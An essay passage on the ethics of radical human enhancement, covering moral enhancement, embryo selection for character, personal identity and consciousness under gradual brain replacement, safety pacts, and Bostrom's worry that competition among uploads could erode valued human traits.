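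Even a modest programme would have trouble meeting one of Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions, that the people chosen for enhancement be visibly altruistic. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes choosing adults with long careers of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and then enhancing these adults in groups through brain implants. That would meet the condition, but no such implant exists, and the proposal's author doesn't yet know how to greatly raise intelligence while leaving people able to examine their own minds. Embryos can't show altruism, so anyone who relied on them instead would have to trust the children's upbringing or find a way to choose good character in advance.

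### Moral enhancement

Moral enhancement aims to improve character or moral judgment rather than intelligence. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that humanity urgently needs it. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) sets out their reasoning. Evolution gave people generosity, a sense of fairness and a wish to punish cheats, which are enough for cooperation in small groups but didn't prepare them to cooperate across countries on nuclear weapons or the climate. Technology lets smaller and smaller groups do enormous damage, and killing many people is easier than saving as many. Further scientific progress without better morals could therefore do more harm than good, and smarter people would speed up that progress.

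A small improvement in everyone's character wouldn't be enough. Suppose a million people could each build a weapon that could end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it each year. The chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year is nearly 10%. A drug that halved each person's chance of using the weapon would only cut this to about 5%. To make the world safe, the treatment would have to work on the most dangerous people, who are also the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say that if anyone develops a safe form of moral enhancement, it should be compulsory, as schooling is.

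The philosopher John Harris supports many kinds of enhancement, but in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) he objects that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. He borrows the idea of a "freedom to fall" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to resist temptation but free to give in to it. Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what people can't help doing. He would rather improve people's reasoning and education, because much wrongdoing depends on false beliefs, such as racist ones.

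Persson and Savulescu reply that making someone kinder doesn't remove their choices. A woman who is kind by nature can still decide to be cruel. She rarely wants to, and nobody considers her less free than a bully. Someone who became equally kind by taking a drug could act for the same reasons as she does. Their reply seems right about changes to dispositions. Harris's objection is stronger against their imaginary "God Machine", which monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intention of anyone about to commit murder. They admit the machine would take away some freedom, but think preventing such crimes could justify that loss.

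According to Fabiano, Tom Douglas defends moral enhancement only for people who choose it. This more limited claim avoids the problem of compulsion, but the people who choose enhancement are seldom the dangerous ones.

The objection from freedom is weaker for embryos than for adults. Every child is born with a temperament it didn't choose, so selecting an embryo for kindness doesn't take away a choice the child would otherwise have had. But it does give parents power over aspects of their child's character that used to be left to chance.

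### What drugs have done so far

Researchers have tested several drugs that seemed to make people behave better, with discouraging results. The best known is the hormone oxytocin. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo before a game in which they could hand money to a stranger and hope to get some back. In the oxytocin group, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% in the placebo group. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with many more people and found no effect on trust.

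Even if oxytocin did make people kinder, they might not be kinder to everyone. De Dreu and colleagues (2011), in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism*, asked Dutch men whether they would sacrifice one person to save several others. Men who had taken oxytocin favoured people with Dutch names over people with German or Arab ones. Fabiano uses this kind of result to argue that a drug could make individuals more cooperative and groups more hostile to each other. That would be the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu want, since the dangers they describe come mostly from large groups failing to cooperate with each other.

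Whether a drug makes people morally better can depend on the moral theory used to judge the change. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett et al., 2010) found that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made people less willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several, and less likely to punish someone who offered them an unfair share of money. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on welfare, might think the drug made people's judgments about killing worse, while someone who believes killing is always wrong would think it made them better.

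These effects were small and temporary. Fabiano worries more about deep changes to people's motives, because a person whose motives had changed might want to change them further in the same direction and have no wish to go back. He proposes developing a balanced set of virtues instead of increasing one trait such as cooperation, and he considers moral enhancement extremely desirable if it meets that condition. But researchers have had trouble improving even one virtue with drugs, so the drug studies give little reason to think that anyone can adjust a whole set.

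### Screening out malevolence

It might be easier to prevent the worst characters than to create excellent ones. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann think that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had extreme levels of these traits, and that an autocrat's personality can greatly affect how many people die. Genetically enhanced people of extraordinary intelligence would probably hold many positions of power, so it would be especially important to keep these traits rare among them.

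Althaus and Baumann don't advocate genetic enhancement. They argue that if it happens anyway, parents or clinics should select against malevolent traits, for example by avoiding embryos whose polygenic scores for those traits are above the 99th percentile. This would reduce the number of extreme cases while hardly changing the average. They think moving the average by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, since a little narcissism may help an entrepreneur and too much trust makes people easier to exploit.

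The first difficulty is deciding what counts as malevolent. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could label all rebellion and independence "antisocial tendencies" and breed a population that never resisted it. Parents might make a milder version of this mistake simply because they want an obedient child. Personality researchers define agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness on standard questionnaires, as a mixture of compassion, respectfulness and trust (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*). Selecting for a high total could make people more deferential as well as more compassionate. A researcher who has to tell a powerful employer that its superintelligence isn't safe needs compassion, but deference would not help.

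These traits are also hard to measure, because most tests are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever manipulator can lie. Psychologists have studied psychopathy largely in people whose crimes or other problems brought them to attention. Althaus and Baumann point out that the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid such attention. A genetic score built from this data might therefore detect impulsive criminals but miss patient schemers. They want measures that people can't fake, perhaps brain scans that show whether someone feels pleasure at another's pain. They also suggest that personal genomics companies could offer Dark Tetrad tests to millions of customers, which would provide a large sample, though customers could still lie.

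The filter would also miss most of the people it was meant to stop. Suppose a score explained 5% of the variation in a malevolent trait, which is within the range of current estimates for ordinary personality traits. Excluding everyone with a score in the top 1% would remove only about 4% of the people in the top 1% for the trait. Most of the people excluded would have been harmless.

### Predicting character from DNA

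Twin studies attribute 30 to 50% of the differences in personality between people to genes, but geneticists have had trouble finding the variants responsible. The largest study so far, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), covered the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. It combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait.

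Common genetic variants explained between 4.8% and 9.3% of the differences in each measured trait. For a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, they explain about 22%. A polygenic score built from common variants could explain roughly these percentages at most, and actual scores explain less. The best score for IQ already explains about 16% of the differences in results on that test. The geneticist Juan Ordoñana told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified*, that personality scores interest researchers but have very limited predictive power and little practical relevance.

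The 2026 study found that family environment hardly distorts the associations between genes and personality, so personality scores should lose little accuracy when parents compare sibling embryos. But even if a score captured everything that common variants explain, choosing the best of ten embryos would improve a personality trait by only a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. A quarter of a standard deviation would move an average person above about 60% of the population. If parents also selected for intelligence and gave the two scores equal weight, they would get only about 71% of the possible gain in each, assuming the scores are unrelated.

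In practice, selection is likely to favour other traits over kindness, because it depends on what researchers can easily measure in large numbers of people. This constraint has already affected research on intelligence. The science historian Emily Merchant says in a UC Davis article that too few people had both given DNA and taken intelligence tests, so researchers studied years of schooling instead. Schooling also depends on family wealth and other circumstances, so a genetic score based on it reflects more than ability.

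The same thing has happened within personality research, where geneticists have studied neuroticism most because of its links to depression and anxiety. An earlier study, *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, found 208 regions of the genome associated with neuroticism, but three with agreeableness and two with conscientiousness. The 2026 study used more data and found many more variants, but a clinic that relied on the earlier results could have selected for calmness much more easily than for compassion.

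Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate the science must be before companies use it to choose embryos, so clinics don't have to wait for better scores. In 2020, some services already screened embryos for IQ, but none screened for Dark Tetrad traits (Althaus and Baumann, 2020).

Some supporters of reprogenetics would leave personality alone for now, partly because it is hard to measure. A commenter on the LessWrong reply to Millidge argues that changing personality interferes with a child's values in ways nobody understands, and that parents may not realise what extreme disagreeableness involves. Better health or ability, by contrast, is useful to people whatever they value. This caution is reasonable, but it would leave the character of a much more able generation to chance and upbringing.

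### Are clever people kinder?

Leaving character unenhanced would matter less if more intelligent people were also kinder. A 2025 paper by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 176 ordinary people with two unusually generous groups. One was 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide where help will do the most good. The other was 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger.

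| Compared with ordinary people | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to charity | More (15.5% of income) | More (10.5% of income) |
| Choosing the more effective charity | More often | More often |
| Concern for others' suffering | No clear difference | Higher |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Worse | No clear difference |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers | Better | Worse |
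| Harder reasoning problems | Better | Better |

Different traits seem to have led the two groups to be generous. Effective altruists stood out for their reasoning and organ donors for their empathy. Within the groups, people with more empathy or better reasoning tended to score higher on several measures of how willing they were to help distant strangers and choose effective charities. The researchers conclude that empathy and reasoning can work together, contrary to a popular view that empathy makes people favour those close to them and reason has to correct this bias.

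The results for actual giving are less comforting. Among both effective altruists and ordinary people, those who scored higher on reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income, and the effective altruists among them also volunteered less. The researchers suggest that careful reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money. When the researchers combined the main measures of empathy into one score, that score never had a significant negative association with generosity. Among effective altruists, the link between empathy and giving was stronger in people who reasoned well. If that link is causal, better reasoning would help compassionate people do more good but wouldn't make anyone compassionate.

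The link between reasoning and giving may not be causal, because Law and colleagues compared people at one point in time and relied on participants' reports of what they gave. Effective altruists also joined a movement that prizes reasoning, which could explain some of the link. The reasoning measures included how much people enjoy thinking and how willing they are to change their minds, but none was a full IQ test. The study therefore can't show how raising someone's IQ by 30 points would affect their kindness.

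Experiments on cooperation offer more direct evidence about intelligence. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos put people into groups with higher or lower intelligence scores and had them play games repeatedly with the same partners. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate much more, especially when cheating brought a quick gain but a larger loss later. Agreeable people also cooperated more, but only for a while. This is a good sign for how enhanced people would treat each other, but weak evidence about how they would treat ordinary people who couldn't punish them for cheating.

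Some evidence also suggests that selecting for intelligence wouldn't make people behave worse. Among nearly 6,000 American children aged nine and ten, those with higher genetic scores for cognitive ability had slightly fewer problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. The correlation was about −0.1, and because the study compared children from different families, their homes may explain part of it. So the available evidence gives no reason to expect modestly smarter people to be crueller, and little reason to expect them to be kinder.

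### Drift from one generation to the next

Enhanced people could start with good values and still have grandchildren with very different ones. Millidge argues that values have changed like this throughout history. Most past societies would see today's values as a decline, while people today see them as progress, and an AI that had misunderstood human values might approve of its own just as much. He therefore rejects the idea that whatever enhanced people come to value must be right because they are human.

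The LessWrong reply agrees that not every change is an improvement. It distinguishes changes that merely happen to a society from changes its members would endorse after learning more and thinking carefully. The abolition of slavery is a good example of the second kind. Abolitionists often appealed to religious beliefs that slaveholders shared, so their opponents could have accepted the argument. Much of the later change in what people value came from new technology, wealth or fashion, not from arguments of this kind.

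That distinction would be harder to apply to a much more intelligent generation. If its members said they had found good reasons to care less about ordinary people, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether those reasons were sound. Slow enhancement would help, because each generation could explain its reasoning to the one before. Parents and children already commonly differ by 15 IQ points, but rarely by 50.

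Greater intelligence might also cause drift directly. *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* suggests that evolution stopped making humans smarter because smarter minds strayed further from the goals evolution had given them. On this view, falling birth rates and obsessive hobbies could be symptoms of that drift. The idea is speculative, and its author offers it only as a hypothesis. Even if it is correct, someone who has one child and spends her evenings playing the cello has drifted from evolution's "goal" of leaving descendants, but hardly from what people value.

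*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* takes the opposite view, that smarter people would have more stable values because they would understand their own minds better and could notice when their motives were changing. But people who noticed such a change might not want to prevent it, and they might use the same understanding to get rid of a conscience that had become inconvenient.

A commenter on that proposal would choose people who have kept promises that required sacrifice, especially when they expected no reward, over people who are merely kind. The commenter argues that general kindness could turn into a wish for the greatest total happiness, which might lead someone to replace existing people with new and happier ones. A promise to the people alive now would rule that out. This makes sense for adult volunteers, but children enhanced as embryos would have promised nothing. Their parents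 could teach them that ordinary people have a claim on them, and laws could protect ordinary people's property and votes, but each new generation would have to decide whether to honour those commitments.

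## Would an upgraded person still be the same person?

Ordinary people could hold an enhanced adult to a promise made before the upgrade only if the person who made it still existed afterward. The volunteer has even more reason to care whether she would survive the upgrade. Bostrom wanted existing people to have the chance to change because human beings are not disposable, and an upgrade that replaced the volunteer with someone else without anyone noticing would treat her as disposable.

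"The same person" can mean the same individual or someone with the same character. A soldier who comes home bitter and silent may seem a different person to his wife, but he still owes his old debts and is still his children's father. Philosophers say he has kept his numerical identity, meaning he is still the same individual. An upgrade could destroy a person's numerical identity, or it could keep her the same individual but give her values she would once have hated.

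### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Suppose Ruth, a translator aged 50, has her brain replaced with chips, one function at a time. Surgeons first replace the tissue that forms new memories with a chip that does the job better. A year later they replace the areas that handle language, then vision, then planning, until no neurons remain. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop selling a similar five-year package, called Merge, that ends with the customer's mental functions in the cloud. Even if Ruth keeps her memories and sense of humour after every operation, whether she survives depends on what a person is.

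One answer is that a person is her body, or at least the part of it that thinks. If thought depends on the living brain and can't move to another material, Ruth dies at some point in the series of operations, even though the rest of her body stays alive. Susan Schneider said in a TNW article (2019) that a few chips wouldn't do serious harm, but that any cut-off, such as 15% or 75% of the brain, seems arbitrary. A blurred boundary can still separate two different things, just as being bald differs from having a full head of hair even though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald. But Ruth would never know before an operation whether it would kill her.

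Many philosophers prefer psychological continuity, the view that people survive by inheriting their own earlier memories, beliefs and character. On this view, Ruth survives if the chips preserve enough of hers. But a drastic upgrade could kill her by changing her memories and character too much, even if it removed no neurons. Copying is also a problem for this view. If the clinic loaded the same data into a second set of chips in another body, two women would remember Ruth's childhood. They couldn't both be Ruth, since one could be in Leeds while the other was in Rome. If both began from the same data, neither would have a better claim to be her.

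Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A surgeon divides a man's brain and transplants the halves into two bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, most people would say the man had survived. Parfit thought a double success could hardly be as bad as death, so he concluded that psychological connection is what matters in survival, rather than identity. A person can have this connection to two people at once, and it can be stronger or weaker. On this view, Ruth loses nothing by having a duplicate. But an upgrade that left her with few of her memories and aims could be nearly as bad as dying, even if everyone agreed that she was still Ruth.

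People who want to merge with AI often compare the mind to software, which can move between machines. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, while minds exist in time and cause things to happen. Their objection defeats the claim that a mind is a program, but a defender can reply that a person is the running process, which does exist in time. The defender still has to explain which process is the person when two copies are running.

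No experiment could settle the dispute, because the woman with the chips would believe she was Ruth whichever theory was true. Turner and Schneider therefore want sellers of brain enhancements to disclose the controversy, as drug companies disclose side effects. They also advise people to add devices to a healthy brain instead of replacing tissue. This is a sensible bet because replacement would kill Ruth if a person is her brain. If a person is her psychology, keeping the tissue would only limit her performance, though competition could make that a serious disadvantage.

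### Would the result be conscious?

A perfect copy of Ruth could be fully conscious and still be somebody else, so Schneider treats consciousness as a separate worry. If chips can't support experience, each operation on a brain area that produces it would take some away, until the person was no longer conscious. This warning assumes only that we don't know whether chips can support experience. The warning about identity assumes more, that there is a fact about whether the survivor is Ruth and that she has reason to care about it, which Parfit would deny. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that consciousness may be "a sort of design ceiling" on human enhancement. AI could keep getting smarter past that limit because it would have no experience to lose.

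Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips would preserve consciousness. He assumes that each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so Ruth, the person whose neurons are replaced, behaves just as before. If she would experience nothing once the last neuron was gone, then her experience of, for example, bright red uniforms at a basketball game must disappear at some point during the replacement.

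If replacing Ruth's neurons with chips ended her conscious experience, that experience could either disappear suddenly or fade. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip could switch off a whole field of experience, and swapping it back would switch it on again. Nothing in the known laws of nature resembles such an abrupt jump. If it faded, then halfway through the replacement Ruth would see a dull pink while sincerely insisting that the uniforms were bright red. She would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet be wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that her experience wouldn't fade at all.

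The philosopher John Searle imagined that at the halfway stage, the patient knows she is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that a new thought such as "I'm going blind" would require a change in how her brain works, and by assumption there isn't one.

In another thought experiment, surgeons give Ruth a silicon backup for part of her brain and a switch between the two. If the neurons produced an experience of red and the chips produced one of blue, an apple on her desk would seem to change colour every time someone flipped the switch, yet she would notice nothing even while staring at it. Chalmers thinks this is absurd, and infers that chips with the same functions as the neurons would produce the same colour experiences.

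He presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. It depends on the assumption that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about her own experience. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* reports Ned Block's objection that this begs the question. If experience depends on the brain's material, it will change as the material changes, and people don't always notice such changes. Block's objection works better against the switch than against the fading, because someone can easily miss a change, but halfway through the replacement Ruth would be wrong about what she is seeing at that moment.

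The other objection is that no chip could match a neuron. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to clear their own metabolic waste. The neuroscientist Anil Seth concludes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a perfect silicon copy is impossible and that the argument therefore "fails at its first hurdle".

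Chalmers answers that his principle covers only systems with the same functions as a brain, so it isn't false if silicon can't provide such a system. But this doesn't help Ruth, who is paying for chips that work differently from her neurons. An argument about exact copies can't guarantee that an improved design is conscious. At most, it shows that silicon itself doesn't prevent consciousness.

Schneider proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace brain tissue responsible for some part of consciousness with a chip, and the patient says whether anything is missing. A report of loss would be good evidence that the chip had failed, but a report of no loss would be less informative, because the patient might say the same without the experience. According to a summary on downes.ca, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem". People who doubt that chips can be conscious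 have no reason to believe a person whose brain is made of them.

### Judging with new standards

Even if Ruth would survive and stay conscious, she still has to decide whether to begin, and the operations would change the standards by which she judges them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes how they evaluate it. Blackford applies this idea to enhancement. Ruth might be making a terrible mistake by her present values, yet she could be glad of it later because the upgrade had changed her values.

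Her later approval would therefore be weak evidence that the upgrade was good for her. Suppose 95% of customers approve of an upgrade that was good for them, but an upgrade that was bad for them changes their tastes so that 90% approve of it too. If good and bad upgrades were equally likely beforehand, a customer's approval would raise the chance that hers was good only from 50% to 51%, while her disapproval would lower it to 33%. Customers would complain only about the failures they still minded, such as the unbearable boredom that the philosopher Bernard Williams expected of an immortal life.

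Blackford thinks people have to choose by the values they hold now, since no outside authority can tell them which values to have. But those values usually include some openness to change. People become parents, join the army or study classical music knowing that it will change what they care about. He adds that if earlier generations had foreseen the decline of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented a change that now seems beneficial. His own argument weakens this example, because people who grew up without the taboos would probably approve of their absence whether or not the change was beneficial.

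Blackford prefers small steps because the first radically enhanced people would have no earlier examples to learn from. He compares radical enhancement to a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but riskier. If people began with moderate enhancement and assessed the results after each stage, each group could learn by observing the one before it, and a mistake would do less damage before people could stop.

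### How small steps add up

Taking stock after every upgrade is unreliable because the upgrade has already changed the person doing it. Suppose each upgrade makes Ruth think a little faster and leaves her a little less patient with slow conversation. Every year she compares herself with the year before and considers it a good trade. After a dozen upgrades, she can't bear to sit through dinner with her sister. Although she approved each step, she would have refused the whole change if anyone had offered it all at once.

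Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an event or an intention still in force. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. If each upgrade preserved 95% of the remaining links, a person would have fewer than half of their original links after 14 upgrades and about a tenth after 45. The chain would never break, so the person would still pass the usual test of psychological continuity.

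People also change gradually in ordinary life. A woman of 60 may have little in common with herself at 15, and hardly anyone thinks the girl should have been able to prevent that. So accumulated change isn't bad in itself. It matters whether Ruth changed for reasons she could have explained to her earlier self or because a chip altered her moods, or even steered her aims. She could protect herself somewhat by writing down at the start what she would refuse to lose, then comparing herself each year with that list as well as with who she was the year before.

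### What patients with implants report

Nobody has had operations like Ruth's. The nearest evidence comes from patients with brain implants, most of them for deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and, experimentally, some psychiatric disorders. These patients' experiences give some idea of how people judge changes in themselves. They can't show whether a person would survive having their brain replaced piece by piece, or stay conscious, because the implants only add to the brain.

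Some of the changes are unwelcome. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions Parkinson's patients who became hypersexual or apathetic. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* describes a patient who developed compulsive shopping and later called it "ridiculous". That patient eventually recognized the problem, but not all patients do. According to *Losing Meaning*, some patients whose personality changed disagree with their families and insist that they haven't changed, or that stimulation has restored their former self.

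A large change can also feel like a return to an earlier self. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes interviews with six patients and five caregivers, held before the implant and again nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. Patients and their families can compare the result with their memories of life before the illness. A healthy person who bought an enhancement would be moving away from her former self, so she couldn't judge its success by how closely she resembled that self.

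The case closest to Paul's problem appears in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications on removing neural implants. Stimulation did nothing for one woman's obsessive-compulsive disorder, but it made her noticeably happier, and she asked to keep it. Her doctors had to decide whether her happiness counted as a benefit. It was a reason to continue the stimulation, but the device had also altered the mood in which she made the request.

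Implants may change people, but this evidence doesn't show how often. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 texts, of which 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and two had original quantitative data. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to a lack of randomised trials. Without them, researchers can't easily separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease and its drugs.

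### Safety pacts

If an upgraded person is a poor judge of her own upgrade, someone else could judge it. In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests "safety pacts" as an idea worth exploring. Before an upgrade, Ruth would give people she trusted the power to reverse it if they believed it had changed her in a way she wouldn't have approved of before. If she were an upload, she could instead copy herself first and let the copy decide, within a set period, whether to reverse the upgrade. The judge would apply the standards Ruth held before the upgrade, which she might have lost because of it.

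The most obvious risk is that the change can't be undone. A surgeon can switch off a brain stimulator but can't put back destroyed brain tissue. If uploading ever works, an upload could restore a backup of herself, but she would forget everything she had learned and everyone she had met since making it.

The judges may also get it wrong. Ruth's friends would have to work out what she would have approved of, and families already disagree with patients over much smaller changes. If the upgrade had made her far more intelligent, she might talk them out of reversing it. An earlier copy would know her old values better than any friend, but it would be just as easy to persuade. It would also have interests of its own, since a ruling against the upgraded Ruth might leave the copy as the only Ruth.

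A six-month trial also won't reveal impatience that builds up over ten years. A longer trial would catch more, but friends might die or buy upgrades themselves, a copy left running would change, and Ruth would lose more of her life if the upgrade were reversed.

An agreement made before an enhancement might not have the authority to bind the person afterward, even if perfect judges applied it. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss people who join a trial of a brain-computer interface and agree to have it removed at the end. By then, some may depend on the device and experience it as part of themselves. A woman known as Patient R, who had to give up an implant that predicted her seizures, said she had lost "a part of me". Zhao and Lin accept that the original consent to the implant can be valid, but they argue that it shouldn't settle the question of removal once the device has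 become part of how someone acts, and they want doctors to ask for consent again.

That is a humane rule for Patient R, whose implant apparently helped her. In a safety pact, the same rule would return the decision to the person whose judgment the pact was meant to check. But ignoring Ruth's wishes could be worse. If she had few psychological links left to her earlier self, Parfit's view would make a forced reversal look more like one woman ending another's life than like Ruth keeping a promise to herself. A pact is therefore most useful soon after a small change that is still reversible. Ruth's friends could reasonably insist on switching off her first chip after a bad month if the surgeons had left the surrounding tissue intact.

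## Would competition remove the traits people value?

Even if a safety pact protected Ruth from an upgrade she would come to regret, she could still lose work to another translator who signed no pact, kept every upgrade that made him money, and now charges half as much. If most of the work goes to people like him, the valued traits could disappear even if every upgrade works as intended and nobody wants to lose them.

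Bostrom examined this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution*, the 2004 paper in which he also suggested the pacts. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep improving things because it has produced ever more complex and intelligent life. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it started, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and look back on a history of progress. Even if that progress was no accident, it could still stop, and Bostrom describes two scenarios in which it does. He doesn't predict either, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

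### Minds for hire

Suppose people can upload their minds, and engineers learn to separate uploads into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more, and companies start renting them out. An upload who needs her accounts done hires an arithmetic module. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module that reads her goals and runs her life accordingly. Another upload may prefer to do these things herself, but she gets less done for the same money, and over time uploads who hire modules take her share of the work.

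In the end, there may be nobody left to enjoy the wealth that competition produces. Bostrom compares the result to a corporation, which can do very complicated things although hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A world of hired modules could be richer and more intelligent than ours, yet contain only things that feel nothing. His objection is that none of them would have a welfare that mattered, not that they would be machines.

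This scenario depends on whether rented modules would work better than whole minds and whether they would lack experience, and nobody knows either. On the first question, Bostrom allows that the most efficient bundle might be about as complex as a human mind, because a mathematics module may need a compatible language module. But human minds may be efficient only within the limits of human neurons, and uploading removes those limits. On the second, Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, considers it an open question whether any sophisticated mind that models itself and the world is conscious. If so, an executive module that ran someone's whole life would probably be conscious.

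In Bostrom's second scenario, everyone stays conscious but does nothing except work. Humour, love, sport and conversation all take time, and the fittest worker of the future might spend none on them, labouring without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This is easier to believe than the first scenario because it doesn't depend on modules or a theory of consciousness, only on employers being able to copy any worker and choosing the one who never wants a day off.

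### Traits that suited an older world

People enjoy these activities because the desires behind them once helped their ancestors survive and have children. Those desires no longer lead people to have as many descendants as they could. If men mainly wanted descendants, they would donate as much sperm as the banks would take, but few do, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium. It would end if circumstances stayed the same for long enough, because groups that want large families would gradually make up more of the population. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in one study.

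For now, people reproduce too slowly to drive down everyone else's income. A child takes about 15 years to mature, and average income has risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult ready to work. If nothing limited copying, the population would outgrow any economy, and incomes would fall until nobody could afford another copy and few could afford to spend time on music.

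Kaj Sotala makes the argument more general in *Technology will destroy human nature*. Sotala thinks minds stay human because people can't join their minds together, rewrite their own desires, copy the best workers or hand all their thinking to software. Each new ability makes possible minds that lack some human trait, and some of those minds will compete better than humans.

His example is an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. In nature the virus needed genes for its protein coat, but in the dish they only slowed copying. By Sotala's figures, the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases, the units of genetic code, to 220 in 74 generations. Spiegelman's own paper reported a smaller loss at that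 point, 83% of the genome.

The RNA could lose so much because Spiegelman kept supplying the enzyme that copied it, and it couldn't replicate outside the dish. A mind that had lost everything except the skills of its trade would similarly depend on a stable market for that trade, and a sudden change might favour people who had kept a wider range of abilities. Sotala's constraints also conflict with each other. He worries that people who could edit their desires would make themselves permanently blissful, but people who wanted nothing would lose the competition to those who had edited themselves to love their jobs.

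### Art as advertising

Art and play might also survive because they signal a person's qualities. A peacock's tail is a sign of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden of it. Some biologists explain human dancing, joking and poetry in a similar way, as signals of health or intelligence that are hard to fake. If they are right, even ruthless competitors might keep writing poems to impress each other.

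Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on display to preserve the traits people value. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Second, there may be easier ways to prove one's qualities. A bank deciding on a loan already looks at financial statements rather than at whether the customer wears an expensive watch, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, the mind would not need to write poetry to prove its abilities. Third, many extravagant displays are worthless in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public. Future minds might show off in ways that present humans would find equally pointless.

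### How fast the shares would change

A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose eudaemonic agents, the beings who keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake, hold 99% of the world's resources. Rivals who have given all that up hold 1%, but their holdings grow 2% a year faster. The ratio between the groups starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1.02 each year, so they draw level after *t* years, where 1.02ᵗ = 99:

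*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232 years

If the rivals' holdings double each year relative to everyone else's, they draw level in under seven.

| Rivals' yearly advantage | Years until shares are equal | Years until eudaemonic agents hold 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 921 | 1,843 |
| 2% | 232 | 464 |
| 10% | 48 | 96 |
| 100% (doubling) | 6.6 | 13.3 |

The rivals' starting share matters much less than their growth rate. If they began with 0.01%, the 2% case would take 465 years and the doubling case just over 13.

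A gap of 2% could separate two groups of ordinary people with different habits. Copying would allow something closer to doubling, or possibly faster growth. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, reports that Hanson expects an economy of uploads ("ems", for emulations) to double at least every month, while the present world economy doubles about every 15 years. At those rates, uploads that started with 1% of the world's resources would hold half of the world's resources within seven months.

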